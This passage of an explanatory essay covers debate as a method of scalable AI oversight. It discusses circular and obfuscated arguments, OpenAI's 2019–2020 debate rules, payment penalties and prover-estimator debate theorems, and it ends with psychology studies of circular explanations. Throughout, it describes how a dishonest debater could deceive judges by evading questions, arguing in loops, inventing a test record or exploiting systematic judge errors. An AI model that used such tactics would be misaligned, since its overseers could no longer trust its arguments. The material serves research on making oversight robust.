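A language model trained like this wouldn't necessarily end up with absurd answers, because where training ends depends on where it starts as well as on how the answers change. If "100 + 100" and "2 × 100" had both started at 200, all four ways of updating would have left them there. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge from its earlier training. If most of its answers are right, making the rest agree with them may well correct more errors than it introduces. Whether methods such as internal coherence maximisation do this in practice can be tested by comparing their answers with correct ones that weren't used in training.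 Success on such a test would be weaker evidence about questions beyond human knowledge, because the model may start out wrong about most of those, and making its answers agree would then pull the few right ones towards the wrong ones.

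## Debate rules that make circular arguments lose

The people in Shah's chain could not see the earlier questions, but a debate transcript shows the whole line of reasoning. If Alice supports a false statement with reasoning that leads back to it, Bob can point to where the statement first appeared. Shah therefore expected circular arguments to be less of a problem for debate than for amplification or market making.

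Shah was unsure about this, because Bob can only point to a loop if all of it appears in the transcript. If the debate lasts five rounds and Alice's loop runs through eight claims, the debate ends before she repeats herself. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate instead of a win for Alice, since neither side can refute the other. He also hoped that a fairly short debate could settle most questions people care about, and that Alice would lose to an opponent who said early on that the question couldn't be settled in the time available.

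None of these hopes is very secure. A debater with a wrong answer would otherwise lose, so it has a reason to learn to argue in a loop if that earns a draw. Debates about long lists are short because each question is smaller than the one before, but the questions in a loop don't keep shrinking. And if Bob has a sound but lengthy argument, Alice can make the early announcement about him. When another participant said he couldn't see why these points should make anyone optimistic, Shah replied only that an opponent in a debate can at least expose short loops, while he knew of no similar safeguard in the other two methods.

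Long loops are also harder to build. To stretch the patch loop to eight claims, Alice needs six more claims between "the patch is safe" and "the suite is reliable", and every link has to look plausible. Bob can attack any weak link before the loop closes.

### The rules OpenAI tried

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debate rules that a team at OpenAI developed in the second half of 2019. People served as debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them and steer the discussion away from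 weak points. So the team repeatedly ran debates, looked for what went wrong, described the fault precisely and wrote a rule against it.

A debate under the resulting rules goes as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write an argument of two to four supporting claims at the same time.
2. Each debater then objects to particular claims in the other's argument or to its overall structure.
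3. For each objection they receive, a debater either concedes it, which adds it to their own argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. When nobody has challenged an objection, or the depth limit has reached zero, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

A debater has 250 characters per round for the claim and its supporting argument, and another 250 for objections. The judge sees all the earlier rounds but should focus on the last, using the others to understand what its claims mean. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so accepts anything both debaters agree on.

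Cross-examination deals with ambiguity by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, for instance just after the opponent wrote the first argument. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debaters later examined, so it can't adapt its answer. The debater may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

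In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the count of two is right, but 5 is counted twice because it is also included with the smaller numbers. If the range excludes 5, it contains only one prime, 7, and the count is wrong. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a meaning before knowing which objection will follow.

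### The patch debate under these rules

We can apply the rules by hand to Alice's loop. Suppose the depth limit is 1, which allows two rounds. Alice claims that the patch is safe, and Bob objects that it isn't. Alice argues that the patch passed the suite and that the suite is reliable. Bob argues that the scanner found a flaw. Bob then objects that nobody has shown the suite can catch a dangerous patch.

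Alice challenges this, because conceding it would mean the judge reads a case whose main premise she no longer defends. The second round is about the suite. Alice argues that the suite passes safe patches and that this patch is one of them. Bob objects that they started by debating whether this patch is safe. The depth limit has reached zero, so the judge decides.

Bob should win, since the judge can see both halves of the loop and his objection names the link between them. But the outcome depends on Bob noticing that link. The last round looks reasonable on its own, because a good suite passes safe patches. If Bob spends his 250 characters on something else, a judge who concentrates on that round may miss the connection. A later version of the experiment gave judges even less time to look back. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited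 people skilled at deception to try to beat the honest debaters, before judges who had five minutes for the final round.

Alice may also be able to keep the loop out of the second round. The team had no settled method for choosing among the challenged objections, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. Alice would then avoid the suite and pick her own objection to Bob's argument, such as that the scanner's warning is a false alarm. The round about the scanner would decide the debate, and the loop would never be examined. Bob can still win if his claim about the scanner is sound. An honest debater needs an argument in which every claim is sound, because he can't count on the debate reaching his opponent's weakest claim.

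Longer loops need more rounds. If each round moves from a claim to one of its reasons, a loop of ten claims takes ten rounds to close. Ten rounds contain at most 10,000 characters of argument and objection, or roughly 1,700 words, which most people can read in ten minutes. A judge in these experiments could therefore have read the whole loop, but might not have recognised the first claim when it was repeated. To save space, debaters could number a piece of text and refer to it by number later. This would also help judges spot loops, because a claim repeated under its old number is hard to miss.

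### Paying to continue

Barnes and Christiano discuss a cruder form of looping in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a random draw decides which debater chooses the next subquestion. The dishonest debater can choose the same question again whenever they win the draw, so the debate may go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge understands. For example, if the honest debater needs ten steps to reach a fact the judge can check, and the dishonest debater returns to the original question at every chance, the honest debater has to win ten draws in a row. With a fair draw, that takes 2,046 rounds on average.

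Barnes and Christiano's solution is a score penalty for recursion. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one is selected at random to choose.

Requiring debaters to spend points would not be enough in this example, because Bob would expect to spend as many as Alice. He does better if he stops and lets her keep spending points on a circular argument, but only if the judge doesn't believe her in the meantime. The proposal therefore has a second part, which one of the people developing the rules described in the market-making discussion. By default, the judge doesn't trust a claim unless both debaters agree on it. If a claim is disputed, the debater who made it has to spend points to trace its support until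 the judge can settle the dispute in the claim's favour.

A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, also from someone working on the rules, explains why this is compatible with assuming that one debater is honest. When the judge sees two different answers, they don't know which came from the honest debater, but they can trust a single answer that nobody has challenged.

To see what these rules reward, suppose Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it by giving a different answer. Barnes and Christiano give no amounts, so the figures here are invented. A debater earns 10 points for getting the judge to accept a disputed answer, each step carries a 1-point penalty, and the debate stops after six steps. The table gives Alice's score first, for a judge who makes no mistakes.

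| Support for Alice's claim | Only Alice pays | Nobody pays | Only Bob pays, for a sound three-step argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, three steps | 7 to 0, claim trusted | 0 to 0, not trusted | Impossible, since both can't be right |
| Finite, eight steps | −6 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 0, not trusted | Impossible, since both can't be right |
| Circular | −6 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 7, not trusted |
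| Infinite | −6 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 7, not trusted |
| None | Nothing to pay for | 0 to 0, not trusted | 0 to 7, not trusted |

If Alice has only a circular argument, her best choice is not to pay, which gives her the same result as offering no reason at all. An answer supported only by an infinite tree of reasons likewise loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support.

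The second row shows a drawback of the rules. A true claim whose support needs eight steps does as badly as a loop, because the debate stops after six. How often this would happen depends on the depth of honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano give partial trees of honest arguments about physics questions, with around 30 nodes in each and less than half the tree drawn. The number of steps in a debate depends on how many levels the tree has, not how many nodes. A balanced tree with two branches at every node has 63 nodes within five steps of the top. Real arguments are lopsided, so some of their paths will be longer.

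The price also has to allow for real judges' mistakes. Suppose a judge would accept a six-step loop 20% of the time and a sound six-step argument 90% of the time. At 1 point per step, Alice can expect to lose 4 points on the loop (0.2 × 10 − 6), while an honest debater can expect to gain 3 (0.9 × 10 − 6). At 0.1 points per step, the loop gains her 1.4 points on average, so she should pay. Any price between about 0.33 and 1.5 points per step would stop the loop without stopping the sound argument. If the judge accepted loops as often as sound arguments, no price would do this, because the payments only work if the judge can already tell the two apart.

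### Who pays to expose the loop?

Shah objected that the payments might punish the wrong side. Bob would have to follow Alice's argument all the way round to show the judge that it is circular, and he would pay for every step.

The reply was that Bob doesn't have to show anything. He gives a different answer and declines to pay. If Alice also declines, the judge sees two conflicting answers and doesn't trust hers. If she pays, she never reaches a point where she can win, so she loses. Her argument fails mainly because the judge distrusts disputed claims by default, which means the debater who wants the judge to believe one has to pay.

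Shah then asked how the judge should decide if neither side pays. The answer was that the judge ignores claims with only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument will pay to present it. This works when one side has a good argument, but sometimes neither does. Suppose someone wrote the suite last week and nobody has tested it. Alice says it is reliable, Bob says it isn't, and neither can support their answer. The judge is right to ignore both claims, but still has to decide about the patch.

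The sensible default for a patch is to leave the program alone until someone gives a reason to change it. There may be no such default when a doctor has to choose between two drugs for a patient who needs one today. Draws also teach the debaters very little, since scoring 0 for both an unsupported "yes" and an unsupported "no" gives a model no incentive to change either answer.

One way out is for Bob to answer instead that nobody knows whether the suite is reliable, and to use one step to show that there is no record of any test. This turns the early announcement that Shah hoped for into a claim with its own support. Christiano's advice to judges in a separate exchange also supports this kind of answer. He said that when no further recursion is possible, the judge should approve "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. Otherwise, the judge should prefer "I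 don't know, but I suspect X" to "definitely X". He thought that circular arguments would have little appeal under this standard, because the judge's uncertainty about the lowest-level claims would extend to every claim that depends on them.

### A debater who never runs out of reasons

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski worried about a debater who can argue forever by answering every objection with another step that looks flawless. If only the final verdict counts, a losing debater has every reason to keep arguing, because they may have the last word when time runs out.

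Demski proposed scoring each turn separately. A player whose reply seems to defeat the opponent's previous statement gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes gets 0 for that turn. The penalty has to be larger than the reward to discourage false replies. Suppose Bob has just caught Alice in a falsehood and the debate ends after each turn with probability *p*. A false reply earns Alice 1 point, and she loses points only if the debate continues long enough for Bob to refute it. With a penalty of 1, the reply is worth 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, which is always positive. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative as long as *p* is below one half, so Alice does better to concede.

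The same penalty can also deter Bob from refuting a lie. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob earns 1 point for refuting it but loses 2 if she makes a convincing reply. When the debate is likely to continue and she can do this more than half the time, he should leave the lie unrefuted. Shah gave a more general reason for doubt in the comments on the post. If every statement, honest or not, has a convincing reply, then the players cannot tell from the game which statements are honest, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome.

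Demski largely accepted this. He added a note to the post calling his analysis "pretty weird" and conceded that he had given little reason to abandon zero-sum scoring. He still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's, that convincing false replies may always exist but are harder to find during training.

His worry about endless arguments still stands after the retraction, and he illustrated it with a sum. Suppose Alice says that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. She says that 2 + 3 is 6 because 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Every step is valid and no claim repeats, so a search for loops finds nothing. Bob has a short, sound argument that the answer is 4: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. Alice replies that she can't say which of his steps is wrong, but one must be, because her argument shows that the answer is 5. She then challenges him to find the mistake in her argument.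 If the debate follows that argument, it never reaches the contradiction.

The debate could avoid this by making each side attack particular claims in the other's argument, which would force Alice to address Bob's short one. Shah suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. The commenter who was working on the rules relied instead on the depth limit, because an answer whose tree of reasons fits within the limit beats answers that have only deeper trees. Payments have the same effect, since Bob pays for his few steps and wins, while after six steps Alice is defending the claim that 2 + 8 is 11. The commenter admitted that the rules leave a gap when the debaters know the answer but no argument for it is both short enough and understandable to people.

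Requiring arguments to end after finitely many steps is not enough, either. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a large, finite argument with a few wrong steps that neither side can locate. Payments don't help Bob there because he doesn't know which branch to pay for. Barnes and Christiano had no solution in 2020, and later protocols such as prover-estimator debate try to provide one.

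### Forbidding a disputed claim in its own defence

A simpler rule would block loops directly by having the debate software list the claims in dispute on the current path and forbid both debaters from citing them. In the patch debate, the list would start with "the patch is safe" and gain "the suite is reliable" in the second round. If Alice then cited the safety of the patch to defend the suite, the software would reject the move. Mackenzie's system DC imposes a similar ban in ordinary dialogue. The 2020 rules have no such ban, so what follows is reasoning about a possible addition.

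Unlike payments, the ban needs no scoring and works even if Bob and the judge miss the repetition. But it doesn't stop infinite arguments or loops that are too long for the debate. As under DE, Alice can also get round it by rewording, for instance by writing "installing this change will do no harm".

Cross-examination might help with the rewording. Bob could ask an earlier copy of Alice whether the two sentences mean the same thing, but she can always insist on some small difference. He would do better to ask for her reasons. Suppose he asks the copy from the end of the first round, "How do you know that installing this change will do no harm?" Her only reason is that the patch passed the suite, and the copy doesn't know that the suite will soon be disputed. Bob can then show the judge that Alice is defending the suite with something she knows only through the suite, so the judge doesn't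 have to decide whether two sentences are equivalent. The question and answer can each be at most 200 characters, which keeps this evidence short.

A well-trained debater would anticipate this and prepare an answer, perhaps that a senior engineer has read the code. But then Alice has committed to a reason outside the circular argument, and Bob can dispute it on its merits. If she gives different reasons when he repeats the question, he can point out the inconsistency to the judge.

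Barnes and colleagues had reservations about cross-examination in general. They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also doubted that the game has any equilibrium, because both debaters are copies of the same model, and each has to be unpredictable to one copy of itself while giving consistent answers through other copies.

People can't copy themselves, so the researchers suggested a version with two-person teams. One member of each team leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument, Bob's absent partner answers her question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate for their team by correctly guessing which came from Bob's partner. The researchers had not tried this. A commenter pointed out that having a person compare the answers helps because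 they can treat "dog" and "canine" as the same when the difference doesn't matter.

The ban can also punish an honest debater whose claims depend on each other. Suppose a program has two routines. The first checks whether a number is even by calling the second to check whether the number below it is odd. The second checks whether a number is odd by calling the first to check whether the number below it is even. Both return the right answer for 0. If Alice argues that each routine is correct because the other is, the ban stops her even though the program works.

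Alice can satisfy the rule by naming the number. The first routine is right about 10 because the second is right about 9, which holds because the first is right about 8, and so on down to 0. These are all different claims, so the ban allows them. Software that looks for reworded claims mustn't treat "right about 10" and "right about 8" as the same claim. It also wouldn't catch the argument that 2 + 2 is 5, because every claim in that argument is new too. The two arguments differ in that Alice's numbers shrink towards something the judge can check, while the numbers in the false sum grow. But requiring every argument to shrink would bring back the problem of deciding which of two questions is simpler.

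Other honest claims support each other because each has some evidence of its own. For example, two crossing answers in a crossword may each fit their clue fairly well and agree on the letter they share. If Bob disputes the across answer, Alice can cite the down answer. If he then disputes the down answer, the ban prevents her from citing the across answer, but she can still cite the across clue and the shared letter, which Bob hasn't disputed. She could also defend the two answers as a single claim, with both clues and the shared letter as her evidence. The ban then makes her argument a few characters longer, and the judge counts each piece of evidence once. If Alice combines the patch and the suite into a single claim in the same way, her only evidence for it is the log.

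## What the proofs about debate assume about recursion

Several researchers have proved theorems about simplified versions of debate, which either replace the judge with an algorithm or treat human judgement as a source that returns an answer to any short question. Hubinger's proof about sums worked because each list was shorter than the one it supported. The theorems about debate also depend on something that runs out. This stops circular arguments from winning, even though none of the theorems contains a rule against them.

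The theorems sort yes-or-no questions by how much computing they take. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP contains the questions for which such an algorithm can check a "yes" answer when given evidence, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether Black wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

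### A game that runs out of moves

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length produces the right answer. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in P, and with one debater supplying evidence it can answer questions in NP.

The proof treats a debate as a formula that begins with alternating phrases, "there is" and "for every". A small example is "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which at least one of x and y is true and y differs from z". Each letter stands for 0 (false) or 1 (true). Alice tries to make the formula true by choosing x and z. Bob tries to make it false by choosing y after seeing x.

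| Alice's x | Bob's y | Result if z = 0 | Result if z = 1 | Winner if Alice picks the best z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | false | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | Alice |

If Alice opens with 0, Bob replies with 0 and wins. If she opens with 1, she has a winning reply to either of his choices, so the formula is true.

This game must end after three moves, because each move gives one letter a value and no move can remove it. The judge then evaluates a formula in which every letter has a value. Alice can't defend x by appealing to z and z by appealing to x, because her moves only assign values and don't give reasons.

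In the general theorem, a move can be a long string of text, which could contain a circular argument. To deal with this, the theorem uses a judge chosen to suit the problem. With a different judge, perfect play instead determines whether Alice can convince that judge whatever Bob replies. If a judge accepts every claim that comes with a reason, Alice can convince it that a dangerous patch is safe without contradicting the theorem.

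Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem also concerns which winning strategies exist, and training may not find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that any theory of scalable oversight should centre on learning.

### Reasons in the order of a computation

The PSPACE theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced this with a more realistic assumption, that an honest debater has only polynomial time. The judge needs far less. In the simplest version, everyone starts with the same step-by-step instructions, and the debate has three stages:

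1. Alice writes out the whole computation, with one entry for each step.
2. Bob names one entry that he thinks is wrong, and the entries that this step reads.
3. The judge looks only at those entries and checks that the disputed one follows from them, asking a human at most a fixed number of questions.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can always name a faulty entry by finding the first one that differs from the correct record. That entry depends only on earlier entries, which are all correct, so it can't follow from them.

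Suppose Alice writes her circular argument in this form. She records in entry 1 that the patch passed, claims in entry 2 that the suite is reliable because of entry 3, and claims in entry 3 that the patch is safe because of entries 1 and 2. Bob points to entry 2. The third entry doesn't exist yet when a computation reaches its second step, so the judge rejects Alice's reason without having to recognise that the argument is circular.

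The same order lets a judge decide after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one gate, and the judge checks that gate's output against its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate Bob named and three to check it. If two gates each copied the other's output, Alice could write 1 for both or 0 for both, and every check of a single gate would succeed. The theorem avoids this problem only because the circuit's wires run from the inputs to the output and never back.

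The doubly-efficient protocol also has a version in which Alice supplies her own argument and the agreed instructions say how to check it. In one example, the question is whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and the instructions are to check that each step of Alice's plan, and its justification, is clearly correct, and then to carry out the plan. Someone who checked Alice's circular argument this way, one step at a time, might well approve it, and then the debate would too. The theorem guarantees only that the debate reaches the verdict a patient human would reach by following the instructions, so a circular argument loses if that human would notice the circularity.

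Meeting the conditions for this guarantee requires a lot of work in practice. To use the protocol on software, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. When human judgements vary, she also predicts how people will answer at each step, for instance that three quarters of them will find a serious flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge polls people. The number of people needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but given the constants in the proof, it is about 20 million even in a favourable case.

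In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without the second debater, Bob, because they doubt that one of two debaters will always be truthful and that both will be equally able. A single prover reports the human judgements that a computation uses, and the judge spot-checks them. One of their methods works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. The judgements are arranged in levels, and a question may depend only on answers from lower levels. The prover must give a short numerical summary of each level at the start, so that it can't later change the lower answers to suit the higher ones. The proof then works upwards from the lowest level, so it needs an order of claims even without a second debater.

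### Prover and estimator

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, goes back to examining only part of an argument. It is meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities.

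1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks the claim is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol works out what these new numbers imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier number. On average, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
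5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.3 that the patch is safe, and Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into two, one about the log and one about the reliability of the suite. If Bob is certain of the first and gives the second 0.8, his numbers imply 0.8 for the patch. Alice gains the difference of 0.5, multiplied by a weight that increases each round. Bob can avoid this by keeping his numbers consistent, but then he has to defend the low ones in each round until the debate reaches the human judge.

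The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on almost every question, whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of levels of recursion and *ρ* is the stability limit. This assumes that she can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the claim (a condition explained below). Soundness means that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. If *ρ* is 2 and *d* is 3, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/16 on almost every question, while an Alice who is right 60% of the time averages at most about 0.6/16 against such a Bob.

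This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, part of the bound on his computation already exceeds a billion. He also has to adapt to the Alice he faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice. Otherwise, Alice may learn a new kind of loop before Bob has learned to doubt it.

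### Does a subclaim have to be simpler?

The theorem applies to problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call recursively decomposable. These problems have an underlying proof and a fixed number of levels of claims. Each bottom-level claim is about part of the proof, and human judgement of that part settles it. At every higher level, a fixed procedure calculates the right answer to a claim from the right answers to its subclaims one level down.

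This definition doesn't require a subclaim to be simpler than the claim it supports. In the standard example the subclaims are smaller, since a claim that 1,024 steps of a computation are correct splits into two claims about 512 steps each. But the definition also allows subclaims that are too hard for either debater. For instance, a computer can quickly tell whether a very large number is prime, but Alice can split the claim that it is prime into claims that it has no divisor in particular ranges, and no known method can check all of those in a reasonable time.

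*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which presents a successor to this protocol, defines a valid split as one where the right answers to the subclaims yield the right answer to the claim. This definition doesn't require a subclaim to differ from the claim it supports. "The patch is safe, because the patch is safe" meets it, since the right answer to the subclaim is also the right answer to the claim. It fails as a complete argument because of a separate requirement that the tree end after *d* levels in questions a human can answer correctly.

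So the level number must get smaller, but the claims don't have to, and the same claim can even recur at a lower level. Suppose the safety of the patch at level 3 rests on the reliability of the suite at level 2, which rests on the safety of the patch at level 1, which rests on the reliability of the suite at level 0. If the human judge can answer the question at level 0 correctly, the correct answers at the higher levels follow from it. The repetition wastes two levels but is otherwise harmless. If the judge can't answer that question, the problem doesn't meet the definition, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

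### A prover who offers a loop

Now suppose the patch is dangerous and the suite is useless, but Alice says the patch is safe and offers this same sequence of claims. We again treat both of her steps as strict. Bob gives every claim a probability of 0. His probabilities are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing until the judge has to say whether the suite is reliable.

If the judge says it isn't, Alice's payoff is zero. If the judge says it is, and Alice has claimed that Bob's number is too low, she gains a full point, 16 times what an honest Alice could be sure of earning with *ρ* at 2. Bob would then learn to give the suite a high probability, because his training rewards him for predicting this judge. The soundness theorem doesn't rule this out, because under the theorem the human answers on the bottom level are correct by definition.

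The protocol offers some protection here because Alice must produce the relevant part of the underlying proof without seeing the rest of the debate. Her circular argument contains no such part, so she has to invent one, perhaps a record of a test that nobody ran. A judge who can check whether the record exists will catch her, but one who only reads what she submits may not.

The proof also assumes, at one step, that the right answers to Alice's subclaims give the right answer to the claim she has split. Suppose the suite is useless but the patch is safe. Alice's split then wrongly implies that the patch is dangerous, because the suite isn't reliable. The proof doesn't cover such a split unless someone has rejected it. Under a rule in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a debater who proposes a split that fails an agreed check loses at once. But the check applies to one split at a time, and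 each half of Alice's loop looks reasonable on its own, so a human carrying out the check would probably approve both.

### How much may depend on one subclaim

Stability limits how quickly small errors can grow. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with at most a small probability *ε*. A split is *ρ*-stable if the answer to the main claim then changes with probability at most *ρε*, no matter how the errors are correlated.

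For example, Alice claims that a majority of published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, an error in any one of those 50 can overturn the result, so *ρ* = 50. A claim that needs ten subclaims to be true together has *ρ* = 10. If each subclaim has a 5% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong at once, the claim fails half the time.

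The clause about how errors coincide matters because the main theorem in the first preprint was wrong. That preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of error in each subclaim separately, which leaves Bob free to combine the errors as he likes. Three researchers who joined the project as authors found the mistake in the theorem and repaired the proof.

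Requiring stability means that some honest arguments lose. One false step can ruin a mathematical proof's conclusion, so Bob can defeat a correct proof with many steps by doubting each step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an incorrect one. They suggest that debaters might settle mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

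Alice's loop, however, is very stable. Given the log, the safety of the patch depends only on the suite, so a 5% chance of error about the suite becomes a 5% chance of error about the patch. This makes *ρ* equal to 1, the lowest possible value for a claim that depends on anything. A stability test catches arguments that depend too much on one doubtful detail, but it doesn't check whether the chain of reasons ever ends in evidence.

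*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes this especially clear, because its protocol is simpler. Alice states an answer for each subclaim. Bob checks that the split is stable enough and then picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that could most affect the result. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, and repeating the debate makes it almost certain that Bob will catch her. One strategy for Bob works against every Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

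With 99 studies at each split, *ρ* = 4 and three levels, a single debate catches a false answer at least once in 64 tries, whereas the full tree has 970,299 end points. For a strict chain of 1,024 steps, repeatedly split in half, *ρ* is 2 and there are ten levels, so the bound is once in 1,024 tries. Random checking then saves nothing over reading the whole chain. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only put questions to the human judge. (This proof assumes that no two end points ask the same question, since a tree that asks one question 99 times tests only one fact.)

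For Alice's loop, the formula gives a probability of 1. She loses every time, provided that the judge knows whether the suite is reliable.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In older recursive debates, Bob chooses which of Alice's subclaims to examine. If he picks a true one, she can defend it and win, even if another is false. In prover-estimator debate, Alice must show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong in the direction she stated. In the table, Bob wins a prover-estimator debate if Alice's average payoff is lower than that of an honest prover with a good argument.

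| Alice's case | Older recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| True, with a stable argument she can defend | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| False, and Bob can find the false subclaim | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| False, but neither can find the false subclaim | Alice usually wins | Bob wins |
| True, but with only a fragile argument | Alice wins | Bob wins |

The third row matters most for a long loop. Suppose Alice's loop runs through 200 plausible claims, the debate has ten rounds, and the judge has no evidence for or against any of the claims. Under the older rules, Bob has to lead the debate to a claim that the judge will reject. No such claim exists, so Alice wins if the judge lets unrefuted claims stand. Under the newer rules, Alice has to lead the debate to a claim that the judge will confirm. She can't, so Bob wins by assigning the claims low probabilities. Neither has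 to follow the loop back to its start, which would take 200 rounds.

A judge who sometimes accepts an unsupported claim weakens this result without reversing it. If the judge accepts the last claim in such loops a fifth of the time, Bob can give every claim a probability of 0.2. Alice then earns nothing on average in the later rounds, and her initial reward is a fifth of what an honest prover with a good argument would earn, so training still favours the honest prover. If the judge accepts these claims every time, Bob has to predict that too, and Alice earns as much from the loop as she would from a sound argument.

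The rewards proposed in 2020 didn't help Bob when he couldn't tell which branch was wrong, but an estimator can express doubt about all the branches at once. The same doubt can also defeat a true claim. If the suite is reliable but nobody has tested it, Bob wins, but this shows only that Alice hasn't established her claim, not that the suite is unreliable.

### Claims that come without an order

In the theorems, the order of claims comes from the instructions, the circuit or the levels of the decomposition. Ordinary debaters have to supply an order themselves. They can easily ensure that the debate ends by counting rounds down to zero, but the theorems also require that the judge can evaluate the last claim correctly.

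The running example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is an AI system that does social science research. It claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most correct papers in the field support it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Suppose that most of these papers justify the assumption by citing one another, and none of them tests it. Bob picks a paper, Alice defends it by citing others, and after a few rounds the judge must decide whether one last paper is correct. The majority is large, so the split into subclaims is stable, and each citation is accurate. The judge will reject the last paper if they ask what data it used, but not if they rely on its reputation or references.

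Repeating the debate helps only if the judge's errors vary from one repetition to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for human answers that vary at random, but leave open what happens when the judge is reliably wrong about certain questions. They also list systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve. A tendency to accept circular arguments would be a systematic error, so it would recur in every repetition, and the debaters would learn to exploit it.

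## Experiments on how people judge circular arguments

Psychologists have tested whether people tend to accept circular arguments, mostly with material much simpler than a debate. In a typical experiment, someone asks why something happens and gets an answer that only repeats the question, for example that arctic hares have white fur because their fur is white. Participants either choose between this answer and an informative one or rate the circular answer by itself.

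### Two answers side by side

Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), in *Why Does Rain Fall?*, showed 33 children aged three or five pictures of two women who supposedly knew why certain familiar things happen. An experimenter read out each woman's explanations. One woman's were always circular, such as a long-winded version of "it rains because water falls from the sky". The other's were informative, for instance that clouds fill up with water until there is too much of it. Each child chose between the two women's explanations four times. The five-year-olds picked the informative explanation 3.5 times on average. The three-year-olds picked it 2.17 times, about what guessing would give.

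These explanations averaged 27 words. Corriveau and Kurkul then cut them to fewer than 13 words and tested 32 other children. The three-year-olds chose the informative explanation 2.56 times out of four, which is better than guessing. Corriveau and Kurkul suggest that the shorter explanations made fewer demands on memory. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the two groups of three-year-olds differed by only 0.39 choices, and children varied so much that a gap this size between groups of 16 or 17 could easily be due to chance. The five-year-olds did slightly worse with the short explanations than with the long ones.

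Corriveau and Kurkul report that Baum, Danovitch and Keil (2008) asked children questions such as why polar bears are white, and found that their preference for non-circular explanations was fragile at age five and robust at age ten.

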